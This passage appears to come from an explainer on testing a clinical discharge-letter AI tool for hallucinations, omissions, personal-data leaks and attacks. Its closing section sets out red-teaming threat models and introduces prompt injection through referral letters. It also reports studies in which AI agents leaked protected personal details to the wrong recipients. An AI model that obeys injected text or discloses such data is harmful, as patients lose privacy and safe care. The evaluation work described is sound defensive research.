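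The denominator of the omission rate is the number of sentences in the conversation, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain, so more small talk lowers the rate without improving the note. This denominator also means that the omission and hallucination rates are not comparable. Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations per note, although the omission rate was only about twice the hallucination rate.

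In *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that takes a patient's history before an appointment. In 100 simulated cases, about 99% of the individual fields were correct, but only 87 histories were entirely correct. Of the system's 58 errors, 28 were of medium severity and none were of high severity.

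*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches Asgari's rate per sentence, so the range probably reflects differences in units and definitions as well as in model quality. The most useful unit for the discharge tool is the letter, because the clinician signs it and the family doctor acts on it.

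### Designing a sound test

The evaluators start by sampling real cases. For the discharge tool, they would draw records at random from the wards that will use it, including long, untidy ones with scanned charts. They would keep these records separate from those the vendor used to improve the tool's instructions. Otherwise, the results would partly reflect how well the vendor had adapted the tool to the test.

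Random sampling is likely to miss rare hazards. If one draft letter in 1,000 misstates an allergy, a test of 300 letters has a 74% chance of finding no such error. The evaluators could add a second set of records from patients with known allergies, and report its results separately because it does not reflect the normal mix of patients.

Next, they write down the definitions, with examples of borderline cases, so that annotators don't each invent their own. They decide, for example, whether normal test results in the record are enough to support "recovering well", and whether a letter omits a drug if it names the drug but not the dose.

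Two clinicians then annotate every letter independently. They should not know whether a model or a colleague wrote the letter, or which version of the tool they are testing, because hoping for a particular result tends to bias their annotations.

Their agreement needs measuring too, and a plain percentage flatters it. Imagine that each clinician flags 20 of 1,000 sentences, but they flag only 10 of the same ones. They agree about 980 sentences, or 98%, although each rejects half of the other's findings. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

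κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of sentences on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags a sentence. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example pₑ is about 0.961, so kappa is only 0.49.

Real clinicians often agree less than this. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians assessed summaries of 30 discharge letters. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, and the lowest was 0.07. They agreed least on the medication section, which also had the most hallucinations. A different measure of reliability gave 0.945 overall, partly because the clinicians answered "yes" to nearly all the simple questions about layout. A vendor could choose to report the higher figure, so a buyer should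 ask how well the annotators agreed on the errors themselves.

Asgari's two severity grades are easy to apply, and a Japanese hospital reused them for its rehabilitation summaries. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major. Finer scales run from no harm to death. Clinicians' agreement on severity seems to depend on the material. Three clinicians reached a kappa of 0.91 when grading errors in intensive-care notes, but in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* agreement on the safety of health advice was only 0.44 to 0.50, perhaps because clinicians tolerate different amounts of risk.

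Severity grades also have to be combined with likelihood, and verbal labels for likelihood can obscure how many errors to expect. Asgari and colleagues class an error as having a "very low" likelihood if it occurs in under 1% of cases. At 200,000 letters a year, that could still mean nearly 2,000 letters with the error. A test of 25 notes is also too small to distinguish an error rate of 1% from zero.

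Finally, the evaluators compare the tool with human work, using the same cases and annotators. Asgari and colleagues compared their two best experiments with an earlier study's count of one error and four omissions per human-written note. One of the two had 84 omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, slightly below the human figure. Only 10 of the 84 were major, but comparing that rate of 0.4 per note with the human figure, which counts all omissions, would wrongly suggest a tenfold improvement. Both experiments were also the best of 18, so their results may be partly due to luck. Clinicians also wrote notes for one of the experiments, and the annotators found slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions in them than in the model's notes.

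### Models against physicians on a poisoning ward

A later study, *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), directly compared medical records written by AI models with those written by humans. It used 256 real cases of acute poisoning from a Chinese hospital. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp received the earlier notes on each patient and wrote the record of the senior physician's first ward round. Three senior emergency physicians graded these records and the originals without knowing who had written them.

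| Average per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| All errors | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models fabricated about as often as the physicians and omitted more than twice as much. The comparison may overstate how often the physicians fabricated. They had seen the patients, while the graders worked from the earlier notes, so something a physician learned at the bedside could have looked like a fabrication.

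DeepSeek made the most errors, yet its records scored highest for overall quality, at 24.1 out of 25 compared with 23.9 for the physicians' records. It did especially well at listing alternative diagnoses and assessing the outlook. Readers who judge records by overall quality may therefore prefer those with more errors.

The graders found high potential for harm in 8 DeepSeek records, 5 from GPT-5.1 and 2 from physicians. Zhu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.02. But a standard chi-square test on those counts gives about 0.16, so differences this large would arise fairly often by chance. They also report no significant difference in average harm scores, which were 0.82 for DeepSeek, 0.71 for GPT-5.1 and 0.45 for physicians on a scale up to 7. But with 256 records in each group and the spread they published, chance does not easily explain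 that gap. It is safer to conclude that the models' records carried somewhat more potential harm on average, and that too few records had high potential for harm to compare the groups on that measure.

### Harm grades in intensive care

In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) tested notes that models wrote from transcripts of simulated ward rounds. Two physicians broke five cases into separate clinical facts, and a third helped them check each fact against the note.

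Claude 3.5 Sonnet omitted 21.6% of the facts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet omitted 9.3%. Invented content rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant. In a further 6% to 8% of cases, a fact in the note was only partly right, for example a lower back scan with no mention that it should be an X-ray.

The physicians judged that most errors had low potential for harm. The older model averaged 6.6 errors per case with no potential for harm, 25.2 with low potential and 0.2 with moderate potential or worse. The newer model averaged 5.0, 15.2 and 0. The physicians judged no error potentially severe or fatal, which is encouraging, but five cases are far too few to reveal a rare fatal error. The physicians also knew which model had written each note, two of them had helped to write the instructions, and they had used one of the five cases to refine those instructions. Their initial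 agreement on what counted as an error had a kappa of 0.58.

The newer model's notes averaged 1,094 words, compared with 535 for the older model's, which may explain much of the fall in omissions. Longer notes give a model more chances to invent details, and they take clinicians longer to check. The template added to the problem because it had a heading for most organ systems, and the models sometimes filled in a heading that nobody had discussed on the round. One note ruled out a blood transfusion that the team had never mentioned.

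### Grading by another model

Expert annotation is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly automate it. Older automatic scores, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count the words that a summary shares with a reference text. They are poorly suited to evaluating safety because "penicillin allergy" and "no penicillin allergy" differ by only one word.

A newer approach uses a second language model as a judge. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* describes a typical version. GPT-4o splits each nursing note into single claims, then checks whether the transcript supports each one. The hallucination rate is the share of claims without support. The researchers also counted the notes with less than 100% support and those with less than 95%. A note with 20 claims, one of them unsupported, has 95% support and passes the lower threshold,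 even if the unsupported claim is about a patient's allergy.

This method cannot find omissions because it only checks claims that are in the note. A judge can look for omissions separately, but the judges that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than guessing.

A judge can produce a plausible error rate even when most of its flags are wrong. Fox's more sensitive check flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones. If 100 of 1,000 discharge letters had an omission, the check would flag 37 of them and 56 of the other 900, or 93 in all. The vendor would report an omission rate of 9.3%, close to the true 10%, although most of the flagged letters were complete and the check had missed 63 letters with omissions.

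Evaluators can remedy this by having clinicians annotate a random sample of the same letters, both flagged and unflagged, and reporting how often the judge missed an error or raised a false alarm. They need to repeat this when the judge or the drafting model changes. Agreement with a single clinician is weak evidence because clinicians often disagree with each other.

### Factuality benchmarks and the reward for guessing

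General factuality benchmarks ask models thousands of questions about the world, usually without giving them a source document. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs one called AA-Omniscience. In the latest results, Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79%, while two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, even the best models gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones.

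The most accurate model is thus not the one that hallucinates least, and a low hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining most questions. To account for this, the benchmark's net score adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and does not change for a refusal. On 100 questions, a model with 60 right and 40 wrong answers scores 20, while one with 50 right, 10 wrong and 40 refusals scores 40.

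Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the great majority of popular benchmarks mark each answer as either right or wrong, and usually treat "I don't know" as wrong. When they do, a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

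Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and not answering earns 0. A model with probability p of being right then scores p − L(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 75% with a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty in the question, so that a model can take it into account when deciding whether to answer. When they tried this on four leading models from late 2025, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

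Benchmark results can also depend on a single lucky run. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models answer easy questions correctly on every attempt, in which the best model scored 92.4%. The discharge tool's evaluators could likewise run each record through the tool several times, since a draft that is correct once may be wrong when a clinician asks for it again.

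These scores can at most help the vendor choose a model to test for the discharge tool, but the scoring rule is worth copying. A tool that leaves the allergy line blank and alerts the clinician should score better than one that guesses.

### How much mitigations help

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects in either direction. In one of Asgari's comparisons, a revised prompt required important negative findings and told the model to write "unknown" when information was missing. Major omissions in 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, and major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, though the second change is too small to support a firm conclusion. In another experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. Compared with the same starting point, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Fox and colleagues found that listing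 facts first helped a judge detect omissions, so a technique that improves checking can make drafting worse.

Retrieval means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports a related experiment in which models interpreted scans and X-rays with and without the patient's clinical details. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compares the stroke treatment advice of single models with that of teams of model instances. The vendor Respan summarises a test in which researchers planted false clinical facts in prompts and tried adding a one-line warning. Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each question twice and decline if it judged that its answers conflicted.

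| Mitigation | Hallucinations or wrong answers, without and with it | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical details supplied with the image | 83.5% and 67.4% of readings | Two thirds of readings still contained a hallucination |
| One-line warning against false facts | 65.9% and 44.2% | The model still often accepted the planted fact |
| Team of model instances (stroke advice) | 33.6% and 20.6% | Omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5% |
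| Two answers, then abstention if they conflict (GPT-5) | 44% and 14% of questions | Correct answers fell from 49% to 42% |

The mitigations in the table cannot be ranked because the tasks and definitions differ, but each one left a substantial risk. Retrieval can also fetch the wrong document, and legal research tools that retrieve real cases still hallucinate.

In the last row, checking for conflicts cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two thirds, yet the safer version would score seven points lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. A consistency check also misses any mistake the model makes twice.

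Abstention can work very well when the model has clear instructions. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to decline unsupported questions reduced GPT-4o's hallucinations to zero on a 50-question test, but the model also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. In a discharge letter, a needless "unknown" becomes an omission unless the clinician fills it in. Developers can also train models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

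None of these experiments isolated the effect of source citations, which link each statement to the passage it came from. A link makes a statement faster to check, but it does not make the statement correct, and it cannot help with omissions, such as a drug that the letter never mentions. Evaluators would need to measure how many statements have a link and how many of the linked passages support them, and test whether clinicians catch more planted errors with the links than without.

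### Claims from controlled tests

A vendor that found one hallucination in every 68 sentences could advertise "98.5% accuracy". That would be correct for sentences, but most buyers would probably think 98.5% of letters were free of errors. A better claim would give the share of letters with at least one major hallucination and the share with at least one major omission. It would also include the tool's version, the source of the records and who did the annotation.

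Respan presents Asgari's 1.47% as a rate of "production hallucination", meaning errors in everyday use, but the figure came from mock consultations in an experiment. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose own product prompts served as the baseline. This affiliation does not make the result wrong, but a buyer would want to know about it.

Vendors can seldom get the missing evidence from published research. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies from before mid-2024. Only six (20%) analysed how the models failed, only one analysed the risks to patient safety, and ten relied entirely on automatic scores. Some newer work has similar gaps. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, found only two that had counted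 hallucinations or errors.

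## Testing for leaks of personal data

A discharge letter can pass every check for hallucinations and omissions and still leak personal data. Comparing the letter with the patient's record won't reveal the leak, because leaked information is usually accurate and does harm by reaching the wrong person.

Personal data can leak by three routes:

- **Memorisation** is a model's retention of training text, which it may later reproduce. If the discharge tool's vendor had trained the model on old letters, a former patient's phone number could turn up in a new one.
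- **Connected data** means the records, documents and earlier conversations that a system can reach while it works. The tool might open the wrong patient's record, or put a relative's illness in the letter.
- **Inference** means working out personal facts from text that looks harmless. A letter without a name may still describe a 47-year-old lighthouse keeper with a rare blood disease.

A vendor that never trains on patient records keeps them out of the first route, but the other two remain.

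### Extracting known training text

In an extraction test, evaluators give the model the start of a passage it is known to have trained on and compare its continuation with the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual set-up, with 50 tokens (words or parts of words) as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. Most researchers count only exact matches, so they treat a continuation with one changed word as safe.

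An output that matches real personal data doesn't prove that the model memorised it. As *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out, a capable model will repeat a passage from its prompt whether or not the passage was in its training data. Models can also guess. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) reports that English prompts produced slightly more correct email addresses, mainly Gmail ones, possibly because the word "mail" in the prompt suggested "gmail". Evaluators therefore need a control, such as similar text that was not in the training data.

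Maricato (2026) used a different control in *Leak It*. The test covered 500 documents with a real email address or phone number, all from the public training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. Each model received the text just before the address or number and produced 32 continuations. A document counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the exact address or number in those continuations and did not produce it after unrelated text.

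The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, leaked addresses from 16.6% of the documents (83), and the smallest, with 410 million, from 5.6%. The largest model's rate was 35.8% for code and 12.1% for prose, which is closer to what a hospital would train on. These rates don't apply to current commercial products, because the models are small and old and the test assumes that the attacker already has the text before the address.

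Models can leak personal data even when prompts contain none. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave 5,000 such prompts to GPT-J-6B, an older model. On average, its replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron company emails in its training data. The researchers checked every address against those emails because models readily invent plausible ones.

The most relevant study for a hospital is *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), in which Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B on 10,000 inpatient records so that it would suggest diagnoses. In 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This doesn't mean that 3,192 patients were exposed, since one output can contain several items and some names may be doctors'.

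Their results also show why a baseline is necessary. When the prompt contained 500 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model reproduced at least 30 tokens in a row in 28.2% of cases. Before fine-tuning, the figure was already 7.2%, presumably because clinical notes contain so much standard wording.

Stopping training early would not have solved the problem. In a related model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, but diagnostic accuracy did not peak until the seventh.

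### Planted markers

Evaluators can also plant invented text in the training data, such as a record of a fictitious patient with a random 12-digit number. After training, they check whether the model completes the number, or assigns it a higher probability than similar numbers they did not plant. The model is very unlikely to produce the number by chance, and the test exposes no real patient's data.

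The evaluators would plant some markers once and others several times. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that models memorise more when text is repeated. If the model reproduces only the markers planted ten times, patients with many near-identical notes are probably more exposed than those with a single note.

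The discharge tool's vendor could do this with its own fine-tuning data, but not with the underlying general-purpose model, because another company has already trained it.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that the person has HIV.

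In a typical test, evaluators score each record by how well the model predicts it, then check whether records from the training data (members) score higher than other records (non-members). They often report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate members from non-members perfectly.

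Some impressive results were due to how researchers had built the test sets. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, uses Wikipedia text about events before the models' training cutoff as members and text about later events as non-members. The two groups mention different events, so software can separate them without using the model. Maricato did this with a simple classifier based on the words in each text, which reached an AUC of 0.97. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, found strong differences between members and non-members in all six datasets it examined.

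*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) shows that tests meant to detect whether a model trained on a text can detect the text's age instead. It compared Wikipedia articles held back from training with articles written after 2023. The tests distinguished the two groups even though the model had trained on neither.

When members and non-members come from the same source, most of the apparent success disappears. On such a benchmark, Maricato's word-based classifier scored 0.65, and adding information from the model's outputs did not significantly improve the score. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two possible reasons. A single passage may have little effect on a model trained on a huge dataset for about one pass, and members and non-members may share so much wording that they are hard to tell apart.

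A hospital that trains its own model can avoid the artefact by setting aside a random sample of records before training. Outsiders who test a finished commercial model usually have no such sample. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without such a sample, nobody can establish how well any attack works, including better attacks developed later.

### Why a failed attack does not prove that nothing leaks

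An average score can hide the risk to the people who are most exposed. Suppose an attack always recognises 10 of 1,000 patients but can only guess about the other 990. Its AUC would be 0.505, almost the same as the 0.5 expected from guessing about everyone.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found that, in medical AI models, overall scores can severely underestimate the risk to individual patients. Larger models left more patients highly exposed, and underrepresented groups were at greater risk. Evaluators should therefore report the risk to the most exposed records as well as the average.

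Testers can also miss a leak by making too few attempts. If a model reveals a phone number once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 32 attempts has a 97% chance of missing it, while someone who tries 5,000 times will almost certainly see it. A model can also retain text that no current method extracts, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes taking into account how much the attacker must already know when interpreting a successful attack. An attack that works only for someone who has most of a patient's history reveals less than one that needs just an age and a postcode.

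### Leaks through connected records

The discharge tool has to read current records, so leaks from those records probably deserve more attention than memorisation. The basic test, already listed in the hazard log, is to search for planted phrases. Evaluators should run it with several clinicians working at once, because a shared assistant can expose information kept from an earlier session, as *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* warns. Attackers can also steal connected data through prompt injection, which requires separate security tests.

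Researchers use the theory of contextual integrity to judge whether information belongs in a letter, which searching for phrases can't determine. Under this theory, a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data that a person may reasonably share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five things to check: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is and on what terms it is shared.

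In a scenario test, evaluators fill test accounts with invented data and give the system a task. Beforehand, they list the facts the recipient needs and the facts the recipient should not get. For example, a patient's HIV status may belong in a letter to the family doctor but not in a fitness note for an employer. The evaluators count both kinds of fact in the output, because a system that sent an empty letter would leak nothing but would also leave out everything the recipient needs.

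*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 936 such tasks on 12 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. In one case, someone in human resources asked for an update on a job candidate, and the agent sent the hiring manager details from a background check.

| Result | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Lowest rate (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) | 32.5% of tasks |
| Highest rate (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK) | 94.4% of tasks |
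| Increase when each task ran five times | 4 to 19 percentage points |
| Credit card information, average | 17.1% |
| Personal preferences, average | 84.7% |

The agents protected obviously sensitive numbers much better than ordinary-looking personal details. The rates don't show how often agents leak in everyday work, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to make leaks more likely, though without asking for the protected information. They also relied on language models to judge which disclosures were inappropriate.

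Leaks can also depend on who is asking. In *CI-Work* (2026), workplace agents leaked more when information went up the hierarchy than when it went down. A hospital should therefore include requests from senior staff in its scenarios.

Clinical tools can also leak information about other people that appears in a patient's record. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* tested for this by adding private details about third parties to consultation transcripts. Every model tested included some of these details in its notes. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced the leaks but did not end them. Limiting the discharge tool to one record at a time would not prevent such leaks, because a father's record may mention his daughter's depression.

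*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* used GPT-4o to grade 81 health-privacy scenarios, and it detected leaks with 93% accuracy. That is adequate when models leak data often, as they did in that study. If leaks were rare, most of the leaks GPT-4o flagged could be false alarms, as with the automated check for omissions.

### Inference from harmless text

Language models make it easier to identify people from small clues in text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that matches anonymous online accounts to real people. The system extracts clues from ordinary posts, searches for candidate matches and checks whether two accounts belong to the same person. Patients could be identified in a similar way from hospital discharge letters shared without names, if the letters mention jobs, villages and unusual illnesses.

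To test for this, evaluators can ask a model to guess facts about patients from such letters and compare the guesses with the truth. They need a baseline here too, because if 70% of a ward's patients are retired, a model that always answers "retired" will be right 70% of the time without using the letters.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, makes a similar distinction in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). In one example, a bank's anonymised loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. The bank can apply this pattern to a new applicant, but that doesn't mean the records contain the applicant's data. One way to test whether an inference depends on a person's data is to produce the dataset or model twice, with and without that person's record, and check whether the inference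 works only when the record is included.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the comparison with and without a record into a mathematical limit. A training method M satisfies it if, for any dataset D, any dataset D′ that differs from it by one record, and any set S of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. A smaller ε (epsilon) tightens the limit. To enforce the limit, developers usually cap each training example's influence on each model update and then add random noise.

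Suppose that δ is negligible and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. At ε = 2, whatever the attacker learns from the model can multiply the odds by at most e^2, or about 7.4. The odds can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most 7.4:1, a probability of 88%. An attacker who began at 1% could reach only 7%. At ε = 8, the first attacker could reach 99.97%, so the guarantee has little value, even if actual attacks perform much worse than that.

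The δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which this limit fails. It needs to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. With 10,000 records and a δ of 1/10,000, a method that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition.

Training a model with differential privacy reduces its accuracy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, at an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google compared its performance with that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy may also lead to more invented answers, the subject of *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

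The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. If a patient's details appeared in ten sequences, the limit for that patient would be ten times as high, at ε = 20, which is too high to guarantee meaningful protection.

Many developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' letters, this would protect those patients, which may be the hospital's main concern. But the VaultGemma team warns that private fine-tuning does not erase personal data the model memorised earlier, so calling the whole model "private" would be misleading.

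Differential privacy limits the added risk of being in a dataset but does not remove it, and it does not protect records that a tool reads while in use. Knolle therefore overstated its protection when telling Physics World (2026) that it offers a "statistical guarantee that no harm would come to you" from being included.

### Other ways to reduce leaks

| Mitigation | What it reduces | What it leaves |
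|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The influence of each training record, within a stated limit | Leaks from connected records; lower accuracy |
| Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training | Memorisation of repeated passages | Memorisation of text that appears once |
| Redaction | Names, dates and other identifiers in the text | Identifiers the software misses; revealing combinations of details |
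| Access controls | The number of people who can use the model and the records it can open | Leaks by authorised users or from permitted records |
| Output filters | Known strings and standard formats, such as phone numbers | Reworded facts; correct facts sent to the wrong person |

The evidence that deduplicating training data reduces leaks is weaker than its reputation suggests. Maricato found that a standard Pythia model leaked data from 12.8% of documents and a version trained on deduplicated text leaked data from 14.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have missed a small benefit. The second model was also trained for about one and a half passes through its smaller dataset, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

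Redaction software misses some sensitive information. Li and colleagues manually reviewed 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with patient records. They found 30 identifiers that an automatic tool had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use, that fell outside the standard definition of protected health information.

Output filters can catch an exact phone number if it is on the operator's block list, but determining whether a diagnosis is a leak requires information about who will read it. Changing the model's sampling settings, which control how varied its output is, made little difference in Maricato's tests.

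For the discharge tool, the best protection is probably to avoid training on patient records and to let separate software control which records the model can open. The model then can't reveal a record it never received, even if it fails to follow instructions. Redaction is less useful because the letter needs the patient's name, dates and medicines.

### "Our model contains no personal data"

This sentence could be true and still mislead hospitals if the vendor put it on its product page. It covers only the model, but a hospital might take it to mean that the whole tool, which reads patient records all day, cannot leak patient data.

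A claim that a model is anonymous would be hard to substantiate. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about people may remain in its parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. This must be true for every person whose data was used in training, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

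A low average leakage rate isn't enough. An output filter isn't enough either, because it doesn't protect against someone who obtains the model itself. An internal model may need less testing than a public one because fewer people can reach it. The Board notes that resisting known attacks doesn't show that a model would resist others. If a company cannot document effective measures, authorities may conclude that it has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

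The Board's draft guidelines of July 2026 add three criteria. Data can safely count as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about the same person, or infer something specific and meaningful about that person from it. Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, but needs further analysis. An attack can count as successful even if it works on just one person, provided the attacker can tell with enough confidence which result is right.

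Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, companies should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people remain identifiable, and restricting access does not by itself make data anonymous. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be anonymous for one party and personal for another. For example, a hospital that still has the original records can identify people whom an outsider could not. The consultation on the draft ended on 30 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

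A vendor that wanted to defend the claim would need:

1. A list of the training sources, including those of any model it built on, and the steps it took to remove personal data.
2. Extraction tests with controls, on the model itself as well as through the product, and results for the most exposed people.
3. Membership inference tests with randomly held-out records.
4. The ε, the δ and the unit of protection, if it used differential privacy.
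5. An analysis of who could obtain the model and what else they might know.
6. A plan to repeat the tests when the model or the known attacks change.

The claim is most plausible for a small model whose training text never contained personal data. Synthetic data can help, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, suggest using it instead of real data where feasible. However, the anonymisation draft warns that synthetic data may also allow people to infer facts about real individuals.

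A vendor that builds on a general-purpose language model will rarely have this evidence, because vendors seldom know everything in the model's training data. The claim may also be false without any attack, since a model that can output a living politician's birthplace is already supplying personal data.

The vendor could make narrower claims instead. It could say that neither it nor its supplier trained the model on customers' patient records, if its contracts and data logs confirm this. It could also report that in 500 test letters, version 3.2 included no marked text from another patient's record. The true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), which would be 1,200 of the tool's 200,000 letters a year.

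## Testing security against attackers

A figure such as 0.6% applies only if the letters in everyday use resemble those in the test, and an attacker will deliberately make some of them different. Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the discharge tool reveal another patient's diagnosis. A random sample of 500 letters has a 95% chance of missing it. An attacker who searches for that wording needs to find it only once and can then reuse it.

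Accuracy tests estimate average performance on ordinary cases, while security tests try to find the worst outcome an attacker could cause. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal under stated test conditions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, who knows how it works and adapts to it. A system can have an attack success rate close to zero on a fixed list of old attacks even though such an attacker would break it within hours.

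### Who attacks, and with what access

Evaluators start with a threat model, which states who might attack, what access they have and what they want. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats it as the key concept in designing a red-teaming exercise, a test in which a team plays the attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list seven kinds of attacker, from a member of the public who can only send prompts to an insider who can change the system's settings. For the discharge tool, a short version might look like this:

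| Attacker | Access | Possible goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who writes a referral letter | Text that the tool will read, but no view of the result | Change a patient's treatment |
| Patient who fills in an online form | A few lines of text, and later a copy of the letter | Obtain a controlled drug |
| Member of staff | The tool itself, with many attempts and a view of every draft | Read the records of a neighbour or former partner |
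| Intruder at a supplier | The model or its updates | Steal records in bulk |

Each row needs its own test. If a team only types hostile questions into the tool, it tests for attacks by a dishonest colleague but learns little about attacks through referral letters.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access an attacker may have to the model: its complete internals, the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or only the finished text. They also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to test whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much that takes.

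That assumption may hold even for a hospital, where a stranger who sends a referral never sees the draft and so can't learn from failures. If the vendor sells the same tool to hundreds of clinics, the stranger might practise on another clinic's copy. It is safer to give the testers full knowledge of the defences and to report separately how they did without that knowledge.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the vendor's instructions, the patient's record and the referral letter as one long text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to follow the labels, but nothing guarantees that it will. The model can therefore follow a sentence in the referral letter as if it were an instruction.

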